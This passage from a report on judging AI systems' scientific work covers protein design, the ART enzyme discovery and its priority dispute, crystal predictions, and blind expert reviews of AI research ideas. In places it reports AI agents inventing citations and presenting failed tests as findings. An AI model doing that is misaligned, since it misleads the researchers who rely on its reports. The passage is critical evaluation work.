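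A comparison on a single target avoids this problem. Adaptyv ran a public competition to design binders for RBX1, a protein that helps cells destroy other proteins. About 3.7% of the entrants' designs worked, compared with 40% of Claude Mythos Preview's when it designed binders for that target alone. Mythos Preview's top-ranked design also bound more tightly than the winning entry. This is fairly good evidence that Claude can match skilled people at the task, though the entrants may have varied a lot in skill and had less computing power. Claude could also search the internet after the competition had ended, and RBX1 was not one of the two newer targets that Anthropic included because they offered no earlier successes to copy.

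Results for a single target can also make the weaker model look stronger. Claude Opus 4.8 was generally weaker than Mythos Preview, but it designed working binders for TNFα, a protein involved in inflammation, while Mythos Preview failed.

Adaptyv and Anthropic released the designed sequences and the experimental data, so other researchers can count the failures themselves. Anthropic disclosed that it had dropped a sixteenth target because the protein clumped together and gave inconclusive data. Anthropic plans further experiments to confirm the hit rates.

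Laboratory tests can show that a designed protein binds its target more easily than they can show which model deserves credit for it. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports evidence of binding across five targets for proteins based on designs by GPT-6.2. OpenAI claims that its models can design proteins by reasoning and writing code, without specialised biology software. In the laboratory tests, however, specialised models helped to supply sequences and select the candidates. The laboratory results therefore measure how well the combination worked, and most of the support for the claim about GPT-6 alone has to come from OpenAI's computational tests.

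### Array-associated reverse transcriptases

Testing a binder means checking whether it sticks to its target. A claim to have found a new biological system is harder to test, because it consists of several claims that need different experiments.

In September 2026 Anthropic announced the discovery of a CRISPR-like gene-editing system. Its scientists had asked Claude to search public databases for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that read RNA and make matching DNA. They gave it five examples, according to *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), an Irish Times article that carries a New York Times report. About 950 agents examined more than 200,000 known reverse transcriptases in 21 hours. They narrowed about 3,500 candidate systems to 20 and wrote detailed reports on those, according to Goel's *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like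 gene-editing system* (2026).

One agent read the raw DNA next to the genes for an unusual group of reverse transcriptases and noticed a repeating sequence. Its instructions had not mentioned repeats, according to SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues named the system array-associated reverse transcriptases (ART) in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. ART consists of the enzyme, a partner gene of unknown function and an array of repeats, and occurs in very large phages called jumbo phages.

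The repeats attracted attention because they resemble CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. In CRISPR, the cell copies an array of repeats into short RNA molecules, which guide a cutting enzyme to matching DNA. But the gaps between repeats in ART are 120 to 220 DNA letters long, compared with about 30 in CRISPR, and SMARTmania notes that the genes for CRISPR's cutting enzymes are missing.

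By late November the evidence for the different parts of the claim was very uneven.

| Claim | Evidence | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| The enzyme, partner gene and repeats occur together | DNA sequences in public databases | Anthropic, and by its own account a Copenhagen group earlier |
| Infected cells copy the array into separate short RNAs | Anthropic's experiments, and data published before the search | Anthropic |
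| The enzymes work as reverse transcriptases | Biochemical tests of several of them | Ginkgo Cloud Lab |
| The system does something useful for the phage | None yet | |
| The system can edit genes | None yet | |

In the earlier data, these RNAs made up as much as 8% of the phage's RNA fifteen minutes after infection. Phages have small genomes and little time to reproduce, so they probably don't make this much of something useless, but the amount doesn't show what the RNAs do.

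When Anthropic announced the system, it had not shown that the enzymes were active. Ginkgo, a biotechnology company that runs experiments to order in an automated laboratory, has since tested this. *Anyone, Anywhere Can Be An Experimental Biochemist* (2026), a post on a Ginkgo employee's blog, Omics! Omics!, reported on 18 November that several of the predicted enzymes work and that they act on the RNA from their own arrays. The experiment used about $14,000 of services at catalogue prices. Ginkgo has a commercial interest in the result because it wants to sell such experiments, but it did the work separately from Anthropic, and anybody can order the same tests.

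Ginkgo's result was useful but not very surprising. The proteins had the sequence features of reverse transcriptases, so most biologists would have expected some of them to be active, and confirming this provided little information. An experiment on what the arrays do would provide much more, such as deleting the array from a phage to see whether the phage still reproduces normally. Similarly, Bonnie Berger of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology says in TecnoAndroid's *Claude scopre un enzima simile a CRISPR* that scientists find interesting patterns in sequences fairly often, and that the bottleneck is working out their function.

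ART was also one of 20 top candidates. Even if it turns out to be important, researchers would need to know what the other 19 do, and preferably what a random sample of the rejected candidates does, to calculate the search's hit rate.

### Who found the repeats first?

Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. He had found them in jumbo phages in 2022, and a company he advised filed a patent in 2023 that covered these and other enzymes. His group had not published its results.

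Mestre had also used Claude heavily. According to The Irish Times, he had given it drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about jumbotrons. He was struck that Anthropic's agents had picked out the same 2022 data on infected bacteria that his group had analysed a year earlier. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. The company described Claude's key contribution as connecting the enzyme with the array and the partner protein. Mestre said his group had made that connection more than a year before.

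The New York Times reviewed messages and figures that seem to support Mestre's account of his research, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said many people in the field knew of these systems. The claim that Mestre made the discovery first therefore looks strong. There is much weaker support for the claim that Claude learned from his files, which Mestre told CNN he can't demonstrate, according to *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, a report carried by Scripps News. He thinks it more likely that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests. The lead author, Peter Yoon, used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR.

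Some of the prior knowledge was public. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* cites a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* that described such an enzyme in the jumbo phage MarsHill and a stretch of noncoding DNA beside it. This reduces the agents' discovery to the finding that the neighbouring DNA contains regular repeats and belongs with the enzyme and a partner gene.

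The dispute affects what the finding shows about Claude, but it doesn't make the finding less likely to be true. If the two groups worked independently, their agreement is some evidence that the repeats are real and worth noticing. An agent that found the repeats by reading unfamiliar DNA may be able to find others, but the finding is much weaker evidence of that ability if the agent had in effect been told where to look. Outsiders would need the exact prompts and the training records to settle which of these happened. An easier approach would be to run the same search on enzyme families that no group has studied.

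Anthropic followed with a second biological result in November, with more laboratory work. Vaults are hollow, barrel-shaped protein structures found in animal cells, and their function is unknown. Claude helped search a database of 15 billion proteins for relatives of the main vault protein and found them in bacteria and phages. The researchers put candidate genes into *E. coli*. Fifteen produced protein that they could purify, and seven of those formed vault-like particles, according to Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026). This rate excludes any genes that failed to produce usable protein, so the rate for all candidates may be lower. The researchers also determined the three-dimensional structure of one phage vault, which has 96 copies of the protein, compared with 78 in the human version.

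Edward Marcotte of the University of Texas told *Science* that the search result was unsurprising, because earlier work had hinted at vault proteins in bacteria and phages. He considered the laboratory confirmation the real advance. Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and now advises the project, found it hard to say how much credit belonged to Claude and how much to Anthropic's enormous resources.

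### Google's AI Co-Scientist

In early 2025, Google's researchers described three biological trials of AI Co-Scientist. On 19 May 2026, *Nature* published peer-reviewed papers on that system and on FutureHouse's Robin. Peer review makes obvious mistakes in the experiments less likely, but it can't supply a comparison the researchers never made.

The first trial looked for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. The system proposed and ranked candidates, and human experts helped choose which to test on leukaemia cells in a dish. In the 2025 preprint, three of five drugs with some earlier supporting evidence reduced the cells' survival. The researchers also tested three drugs that nobody had proposed for this disease, and one, KIRA6, worked in several types of leukaemia cell.

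How strongly these results show skill depends on how many other drugs would pass the same test. Many compounds harm cancer cells in a dish at a high enough dose. If 20% of the drugs an expert might plausibly pick would pass, at least one of three random picks would pass 49% of the time, and three or more of five would pass about 6% of the time. On that assumption, the result for the better-supported drugs is moderately good evidence of skill, and the KIRA6 result is hardly evidence at all. But the system and the experts chose the drugs together, so the skill could belong to either. Testing random drugs from the same library alongside them would have replaced the assumed 20% with a measured rate.

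KIRA6 also shows how a hit can leave the explanation untested. The system proposed it because it targets IRE1α, a protein that helps cells cope with stress. Biochemists had already found that KIRA6 also blocks other proteins, including KIT, which some leukaemias depend on, so the death of treated cells doesn't show which target mattered. If KIRA6 killed cells without IRE1α just as readily, the system's explanation would be wrong even though its prediction was right.

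The second trial, on liver fibrosis (scarring of the liver), did include a human comparison. Gary Peltz of Stanford asked the system for drug targets and tested drugs in organoids, small pieces of human liver tissue grown in the laboratory. Drugs against two of the system's three suggested targets reduced fibrosis. Peltz had picked two other targets himself, but drugs against them did not reduce fibrosis.

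This is the right kind of comparison, but it is far too small. If two of the five targets work, both would be among the system's three by chance 30% of the time. One senior scientist's picks are also weak evidence of what the field as a whole would have chosen. The result's novelty is doubtful too. Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics told New Scientist that the drugs were already well established as treatments for fibrosis in research models, and that he saw nothing new in the result.

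The third trial is the most famous, although it didn't test a new prediction. José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London had spent years studying pieces of DNA that move between bacteria. These pieces build their own protein shells but need tails from phages to enter a new cell. The group wanted to know how identical pieces turned up in many different species of bacteria. They had found, but not yet published, that the pieces can take tails from different phages and that each kind of tail lets them enter different bacteria. Within two days, AI Co-Scientist proposed this explanation and ranked it first among its hypotheses.

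The answer existed before the system produced it, so this was a known-answer test, which raises a concern about contamination. The group had reported in a 2023 paper that the pieces take tails from phages, and the system had access to that paper. New Scientist pointed this out in March 2025. Penadés agreed that the parts of the answer had already been published, but said the system had put them together.

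The remaining step, from taking tails to taking them from phages of several species, may have been small or large. People who already know an answer tend to find it obvious, so the critics' impression and Penadés's surprise are both weak evidence. Somebody could measure the step by giving biologists outside the group the 2023 paper and the same question, then counting how many propose the same explanation. If half of them did, the AI trial would show that the system reads the literature well, which is useful but less than the headlines claimed.

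### Robin and macular degeneration

Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, used laboratory results to propose the next experiment. It combines two agents that search the literature, Crow and Falcon, with a third, Finch, that analyses data. In a commentary that *Nature* published with the two papers, Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine saw this link between forming hypotheses and analysing results as an advance on earlier systems.

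The AI system Robin looked for drugs to treat dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss in old age. In a healthy eye, a layer of cells behind the retina takes in worn-out material from the light-sensing cells. Robin proposed that drugs which make these cells take in more might help. FutureHouse's scientists tested a first batch of its suggested drugs on cultured cells. One that worked was Y-27632, which blocks a family of enzymes called ROCK. Robin then suggested measuring which genes the drug switched on. After a second round of tests, it chose ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.

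Ripasudil's success adds little evidence that Robin can pick drugs, because it blocks the same enzymes as Y-27632 and was likely to work once Y-27632 had. It is still the better candidate in practice, because doctors already use it in people's eyes. People carried out every experiment, so Robin automated only the intellectual steps in the cycle of hypothesis and experiment.

The improvement seen in cultured cells may not occur in an ageing eye, and swallowing more debris may not slow the disease. Researchers had already studied ROCK blockers in connection with macular degeneration, which makes the idea more plausible but less novel. A fair baseline would have been a set of drugs that eye specialists picked for the same cell test without Robin's help. Without that comparison, the work shows that an AI system can take part in a sensible cycle of experiments, but not that it chooses drugs better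 than specialists do.

### New crystals, or known ones

Everyone agreed which compound was being tested in the drug trials, but in materials science there was a dispute over what an automated laboratory had made.

GNoME, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts which crystals should be stable. In November 2023 its developers reported 2.2 million new crystal structures, of which about 380,000 were stable by their measure. A crystal counts as stable if no combination of competing compounds has lower energy, according to a calculation that ignores temperature. The developers also reported that other scientists had independently made 736 of the structures.

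Those 736 crystals are real successes, because GNoME's developers had not started from them. They are about 0.2% of the 380,000 stable predictions, but this is not a success rate, since nobody had tried to make most of the others. To estimate the success rate, a laboratory would need to try to make every crystal in a random sample of those predictions and report the failures.

Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined the published list of predicted crystals in 2024. They found scant evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known compounds, with one element swapped for a similar one. Many others contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium, which few people would want in a practical material. They also objected to the word "material" for a compound with no demonstrated use.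 Google DeepMind stood by its claims and pointed to the hundreds of predicted crystals that others had made. Both sides can be right, because the reply supports the stability predictions, while the criticism is mainly about whether the stable crystals are useful.

The A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, went further by synthesizing its target compounds. The original paper, published in the same week, reported that robots made 41 of 58 new compounds in 17 days. The laboratory identified each product by shining X-rays through the powder and using software to match the pattern of reflected rays to the predicted crystal.

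This identification was the weak point. Suppose the prediction is a crystal in which two metals, A and B, alternate in fixed positions. In the actual product, A and B may be mixed at random over the same positions, and chemists may have known that mixed compound for decades. Both versions have the same strong peaks in the X-ray pattern. The ordered version should also produce extra peaks, but these are often weak and easily lost in the noise. Software that checks the pattern against the predicted crystal can therefore report a good match when the product is the mixed compound.

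In a 2024 paper, a group including Leslie Schoop of Princeton and Robert Palgrave of University College London examined the A-Lab's products one by one and concluded that it had not discovered any new materials. They found some poor matches between patterns and structures, and many products that were more likely to be known, disordered compounds. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, accepted that a human expert could analyse the samples better, but replied that the A-Lab paper was meant to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

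That defence is reasonable for the robots, which mixed, heated and measured powders for 17 days with little help, but not for the count of new compounds. A 71% success rate means little if the same software that searches for a match also decides whether there is one. The laboratory could easily have run a known-answer test by giving the software patterns from known disordered compounds and counting how often it reported an ordered one.

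### What a fair comparison would need

Anthropic's own drug research shows how study design can undermine a comparison. In July 2026 the company bought Mithril Medicine, a one-person firm that used Claude to coordinate experiments at outside laboratories. Mithril tested an antibody in mice with a rare muscular dystrophy. Infobae's *Anthropic entra a la medicina* (2026) reports that seven treated mice had nearly twice the grip strength of four untreated ones. But the researchers assigned treatment by litter rather than at random. They also tested the treated mice 126 to 161 days after the untreated ones, and the colony moved between the two sets of tests.

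Any change over those months in the food, the handling or the person taking the measurements would have affected one group and not the other. Mice from the same litter also resemble each other, so eleven animals provide less information than eleven unrelated ones would. The effect is large and may well be real, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the antibody from that of everything else that differed between the groups.

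Researchers comparing AI hypotheses with human ones can use safeguards from drug trials. Both sides should answer the same question with access to the same literature, and state in advance what result would count as a success. An independent person should then remove anything that reveals the source of each hypothesis and choose at random which ones to test. If the system's developers pick the AI hypotheses, the test measures their judgement as well as the system's output. To compare the hypotheses each side ranks highest, researchers can limit the random draw to each side's top ten.

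The people who run and analyse the experiments shouldn't know where a hypothesis came from. This matters most when somebody has to judge whether an X-ray pattern fits or a cell looks healthy. The researchers should also run the same tests on drugs picked at random from the same library, to measure the hit rate expected by chance. They should report every hypothesis they drew, including any they couldn't test because they couldn't buy the compound or the protein wouldn't fold. Otherwise a side could raise its hit rate by proposing hypotheses that can't be tested.

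Such a trial would be expensive. Suppose 15% of human hypotheses and 30% of AI hypotheses would succeed. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance threshold, the researchers would need about 120 hypotheses from each source. If each test cost as much as Ginkgo's, the total would be about $3.4 million. A large AI company could easily afford that, but most university laboratories probably could not.

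None of the laboratory studies described here meets all these conditions. The protein-binder campaign comes closest, with outside laboratories, a large sample, published failures and entries by human designers for some of the same targets, but it lacked a random draw and equal resources for both sides. Peltz's liver experiment tested human and AI choices side by side, but only five in total.

A computer science study has a better design, partly because its experiments need no cells or mice. Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang of Stanford recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them an idea, written by either an expert or a language model, to turn into a working project. Reviewers then rated the finished work without knowing where the idea came from. As noted earlier, ratings fell more for the AI ideas than for the human ones between the written proposal and the finished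 project. The study relied on expert ratings rather than measurements, and its models were older than today's. Still, the result is a reason to distrust any comparison of AI and human ideas made before the ideas are tested.

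## Blind ratings and peer review by experts

Most AI-generated hypotheses will never be tested in a laboratory, and no experiment can show whether a question was worth asking. Evaluators therefore often ask experts to rate AI output, usually without telling them whether a person or a machine produced it.

### How a blind comparison works

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared research ideas from 49 experts in natural language processing with ideas from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model is long out of date, but the study's design is still a good guide to what a fair comparison needs.

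Si and colleagues fixed seven topics, such as reducing bias and improving mathematical reasoning. Otherwise, the agent might have chosen safer topics than the humans, and raters might have marked down its topics instead of its ideas. Whenever a human participant chose a topic, the agent also wrote an idea on it. All the ideas followed the same template, from the problem statement to a fallback plan, and a language model then rewrote them in one style. One of the researchers checked that the human ideas had kept their content. In a small trial, experts who tried to tell the rewritten AI ideas from the human ones were right half the time, no better than guessing.

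Blinding does not always work this well. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), reviewers flagged 86% of AI proposals as AI-generated, but also 39% of human papers. With equal numbers of each, they would have been right about 74% of the time. Raters who can guess an idea's source may be scoring their opinion of AI, so it is sensible to ask them to guess. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026) includes this step in a comparison of 32 one-page proposals, eight by human experts and 24 by AI assistants. Its designers also corrected the spelling and grammar of the human proposals, since typing mistakes could have revealed which proposals were human.

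In Si and colleagues' study, 79 experts wrote 298 reviews, with two to four for each idea. Each reviewer received at least one human idea and one AI idea, so that a harsh reviewer would not lower the scores of only one group. Reviewers scored novelty, excitement, feasibility and expected effectiveness separately from 1 to 10, then gave an overall score. The overall score correlated at 0.85 with excitement and 0.73 with novelty, but only 0.10 with feasibility, so on its own it would have given almost no information about whether anyone could carry out the idea.

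The AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a difference of a little under half a standard deviation. The novelty result held whether the researchers treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility (6.34 against 6.61) and slightly higher overall (4.85 against 4.68), but both differences could easily be due to chance. When one of the researchers picked the best AI ideas by hand instead of using the agent's ranking, the AI ideas' average overall score rose to 5.34.

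The comparison probably favoured the AI system. The agent generated 4,000 ideas on each topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and reviewers saw only its highest-ranked ones. Of the 49 human participants, 37 thought of their idea on the spot. On average, they placed it in about the top 43% of their own past ideas, so it was fairly ordinary for them.

### What happened when people carried out the ideas

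A follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), tested whether these ratings held up once the ideas were carried out. It randomly assigned 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent about 100 hours writing the code, running the experiments and producing a four-page paper. They could change experimental details but not the proposed method. Then 58 experts wrote 181 reviews without knowing where the ideas had come from.

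| Scale (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The study is strong evidence that the AI ideas lost their advantage, because their scores fell by 1.0 to 1.8 points more than those of the human ideas, depending on the scale, and each of the four differences is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that the AI ideas ended up worse is weak. The human ideas' lead in excitement, effectiveness and overall quality is statistically significant if each review counts as a separate data point, but not if each idea does. Counting ideas is safer, because four or five reviews of the same project are not independent.

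Changes to the plans explain little of the fall. The researchers altered about three details per project in both groups. Six AI ideas lost a planned human evaluation because it would have cost too much. One of these proposals had impressed a reviewer by promising to recruit native speakers of different languages, and a reviewer of the finished paper complained that they were missing. But the result was almost the same when Si and colleagues left out all six. The people working on AI ideas also spent fewer hours on average (94 against 113), though reviewers rated the quality of the code the same in both groups.

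The main cause seems to be that reviewers now had results to look at. When reading proposals, they had often assumed that the method would work, and some wrote that it would be exciting if it did. In the finished papers, they could see that a method barely beat a simple alternative, used too much computing power, or had not been compared with earlier work.

The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, since an idea does not become less original when somebody tries it. Reviewers may have recognised familiar methods once they saw the details, or disappointment with the results may have lowered all the scores they gave. They could also count more recent papers as existing work in the second review, but this was also true for the human ideas, which kept their novelty scores. If either of the first two explanations is right, a novelty score depends on more than how novel the idea is.

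Ratings of the proposals hardly predicted ratings of the finished projects. The correlation between the two overall scores was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. With samples this small, neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero, and disagreement between reviewers would push both towards zero even if the quality of an idea never changed. Still, using the proposal scores to choose projects would have helped a funder very little. The ideas were all about ways of prompting language models, and nobody knows how far the finding extends to fields where projects take years.

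### Newer models and other fields

Studies from 2026 have used newer models but different designs, so they do not directly show whether the fall after execution has shrunk. *IdeaTaste* compared proposals from six models with human papers and found the AI proposals weaker, mainly in execution. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) found nearly the reverse in economics, where AI-generated research trailed human research by 2.23 standard deviations in idea quality and by 0.90 in execution. The fields may differ because a paper about AI methods tends to depend on its experiments, while an economist with a clever question and a good source of data has already done much of the work.

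People may do about as well with an AI partner as with a human one. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), proposals by a person and an AI system scored only 0.04 points higher than proposals by two people, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.31 to 0.40. However, the topics were not closely matched, as the proposals being compared addressed the same research question in only one of 20 cases.

In the largest study, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 26 models propose hypotheses about questions from recent papers, mostly in biology and medicine, and asked the scientists who wrote those papers to rate them. The study collected 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists, but gave them no human ideas to compare. When scientists decided whether they would adopt a hypothesis, its probability of being true mattered about two and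 a half times as much as its novelty. They also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own, even though they rated these as less novel.

This looks like the opposite of what Si and colleagues found in 2024, when overall scores correlated with novelty and excitement. The results probably differ because the reviewers were asked different questions. Reviewers who judge whether an idea would make a good paper can favor a risky one because they won't have to spend two years working on it themselves. Evaluators who want to know which AI ideas scientists would use should therefore ask that directly instead of asking for a general score.

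### AI-written papers in peer review

Some developers have put whole AI-written papers through peer review. Sakana AI submitted three papers written by its AI Scientist-v2 system to a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), with the organisers' cooperation. The reviewers did not know which submissions came from the system. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it in about the top 45% of submissions, according to *Boundlessness Overtaking Benchmarks*. Sakana AI then withdrew the paper, as it had agreed beforehand.

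The company acknowledged that its staff had chosen the three papers from a larger number and that such workshops usually accept 60–70% of submissions. At that rate, about two of three ordinary submissions would be accepted. The company also found embarrassing mistakes in the citations, including one that credited a famous type of neural network to the wrong author.

Another company, Intology, reported that the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics had accepted a paper by its system Zochi in 2025, although people helped to prepare the manuscript and reply to the reviewers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026) point out that an acceptance shows little about how reliably a system does good research, because a developer can submit many papers and announce only the successes. Readers need to know the number of attempts,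 as they do for a single confirmed hit in the laboratory.

Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, avoided this problem by publishing all its submissions and reviews. Every paper had to have an AI system as its main author. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, who organised or helped to run the conference, report in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) that it received 253 complete papers. AI reviewers scored all of them, the organisers invited human experts to assess the top 79, and the programme committee accepted 48, or 19% of the complete papers. Authors said that AI had done at least 95% of the work at every stage for about 23% of the submissions, but only 15% of the accepted papers.

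An automatic search flagged 56% of the complete papers for citing at least one reference that might not exist. The search may have missed some real publications, though several authors also complained that their AI systems had invented references. The AI reviewers ranked 174 papers too low for human experts to see, so the conference provides no evidence of what the experts would have thought of them.

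Kirgis and colleagues wanted reviewers who knew the problem better than a conference referee normally does. They took the central research questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and separate funds for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing for the conference.

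The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas. But the agents abandoned these hypotheses after small, weak tests and presented the failures as findings. One agent was looking for a way to detect when a model's new data differ from the data it learned from. It tested a few signals inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". Both papers also exceeded the page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without a review.

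This result calls for caution because the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. But the criticisms were specific, and AI reviewers that the agents consulted had raised many of the same ones. The team also saw most of the same failures when it repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, two papers are far too few to estimate how often agents would succeed, and stronger models have come out since.

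### How reliable reviewers are

All these results depend on human judgement, which researchers have measured in several ways. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and Kirgis and colleagues add that a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. These two figures are compatible. If each committee accepts 25 of 100 papers and they disagree on 25, they both accept the same 12 or 13, so each rejects about half of what the other accepts. Two committees choosing 25 papers at random would disagree on about 37 or 38.

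Agreement is lower still when people judge ideas without results. In their 2024 study, Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two halves, used one half to pick the best and worst quarters of the ideas, and found that the other half agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same measure gave 66% for papers at NeurIPS 2021 and 72% for a set of ICLR 2024 papers. Across pairs of papers from 46 conferences, Bao and colleagues found that two reviewers preferred the same paper 61% of the time.

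*The AI Scientist* (2024), the paper on Sakana AI's earlier system, reports a correlation of only 0.14 between two human reviewers' scores for 500 ICLR papers. A standard formula shows how many reviewers it would take to get a dependable score. If *r* is the correlation between two reviewers, the average of *k* reviewers should correlate with the average of another *k* at

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

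With *r* = 0.14, the average rating from four reviewers has a reliability of 0.39, and it takes about 25 reviewers to reach 0.8. An evaluator can therefore learn very little about one idea from three or four ratings. Comparing two large groups of ideas is easier because the random part of the disagreement averages out, so Si and colleagues could detect a difference in novelty even though their reviewers barely agreed about individual ideas.

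Reviewers also notice different things. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found that one human reviewer of a paper in a Nature-family journal raised only 25.8% of the points that another had raised. Editors often choose reviewers with different expertise, so some of this difference is intentional, but it also means that any one reviewer misses a lot.

Planted errors measure more directly how well reviewers catch mistakes, because the tester knows what there is to find. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) put nine major errors into each of three medical papers and sent the papers to BMJ reviewers. On average the reviewers found between 2.6 and 3.0 of the nine, and training helped very little. Three reviewers who each found 30% of the errors would together find about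 two thirds, if they worked independently and every error was equally hard to spot. The real share is probably lower, because reviewers tend to find the same easy ones. Reviewers might do better or worse with AI-written papers, which can contain errors in places where a human author would rarely make them.

### Ideas copied from uncited work

A reviewer can also miss that an idea is not new. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 AI-generated research documents. The experts judged that 24% of the documents matched an existing paper's method step by step or borrowed heavily from one. The documents did not credit these papers, and Gupta and Pruthi confirmed the cases with the papers' authors. Automatic plagiarism detectors were little help because the documents described the borrowed methods in new words.

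The experts in that study were searching for a source, while a rater in an ordinary blind comparison has many other things to judge. In 2024, Si and colleagues' reviewers spent about half an hour on each idea, and 80 of their 298 reviews linked to existing papers to show that an idea was not novel. But a rater who has never come across the source will probably score a copied idea as original, so a novelty score depends partly on what the rater has read. This probably favours AI systems, which train on far more papers than anyone could read. Human researchers also reinvent ideas and borrow them without credit, so the same search would have to be run on human proposals to find out how much of the 24% is peculiar to AI.

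A practical remedy is to give someone other than the raters several hours to search for earlier versions of the idea, and to show the raters what that person found before they score novelty.

### What a rating can support

Averaging over many raters removes their individual quirks but not the assumptions they share. Expert ratings measure how good an idea looks to people trained in the field today. These ratings are often a reasonable guide to whether the idea is right, but they become less reliable as AI systems move further from what those people know.

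Experts can reject a correct idea because it does not fit what they believe. In 1983 the Gastroenterological Society of Australia rejected Barry Marshall's abstract about bacteria that he and Robin Warren had found in inflamed stomachs, though it accepted 56 of the 67 abstracts submitted that year. The bacteria cause most stomach ulcers, and the two men won a Nobel Prize in 2005 for the discovery. Marshall could explain his idea in terms his critics understood, but an AI system's idea may be harder to follow. Bao and colleagues found that scientists prefer hypotheses like their own, which suggests that unfamiliar ideas are at a disadvantage.

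In *IdeaTaste*, AI proposals that resembled some human idea trailed the human papers by 8 points in execution, and those without a human counterpart trailed by 15. The unfamiliar proposals may really have been worse, or the reviewers may have been less able to see how they would work. Carrying out a random sample of both kinds of AI proposal would settle the question, but more ratings from the same kind of reviewer would not.

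Experts can also accept a wrong idea because it reads well. The AI ideas in Si and colleagues' studies scored highest before anyone had tried them. Fluent writing can hide poor judgement in reviews as well. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), an outside test of Sakana AI's first system, found that the system's peer reviews were plausible enough that editors might not immediately recognise them as AI-generated. Yet the system recommended accepting only one of ten human-written papers, which human reviewers had rejected, and it rejected four that they had accepted. Training a system to raise its expert ratings could make the problem worse, because it can improve its score by becoming either more persuasive or more accurate.

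The strongest argument for expert review is that only experts can make some judgements. A laboratory test can show that a drug kills leukaemia cells, and Lean can verify that a theorem follows from its axioms, but neither can show that the result was worth having. Citations and prizes come later, but they are also expert opinions. Bao and colleagues go further and argue that scientific communities create and revise the standards for what counts as novel or probable, so no fixed outside standard could replace their judgement.

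This reply seems right about significance, but not about truth. Whether a hypothesis is true does not depend on what anyone thinks of it, and ratings are a poor substitute for a test wherever one is possible. Evaluators can ask separately how likely a claim is to be true and how much it would matter if it were. They should later check the first answer against an experiment or a proof. Some of Si and colleagues' reviewers were already answering the second question when they wrote that they would be excited if the experiments worked, though it may have been a mistake to combine that answer with their doubts in a single rating.

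Experts can often judge whether a claim matters even when they cannot follow the argument for it. Number theorists knew what would follow from the Riemann hypothesis long before there was a proof, so they did not need to read 17 million lines of Lean to say that it mattered. They would have much more trouble judging a claim that used concepts nobody had yet learned. Even a fair panel could then give only a provisional rating, and the evaluator would do better to record it and ask again in a few years.

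## AI judges and experiments in supervising stronger systems

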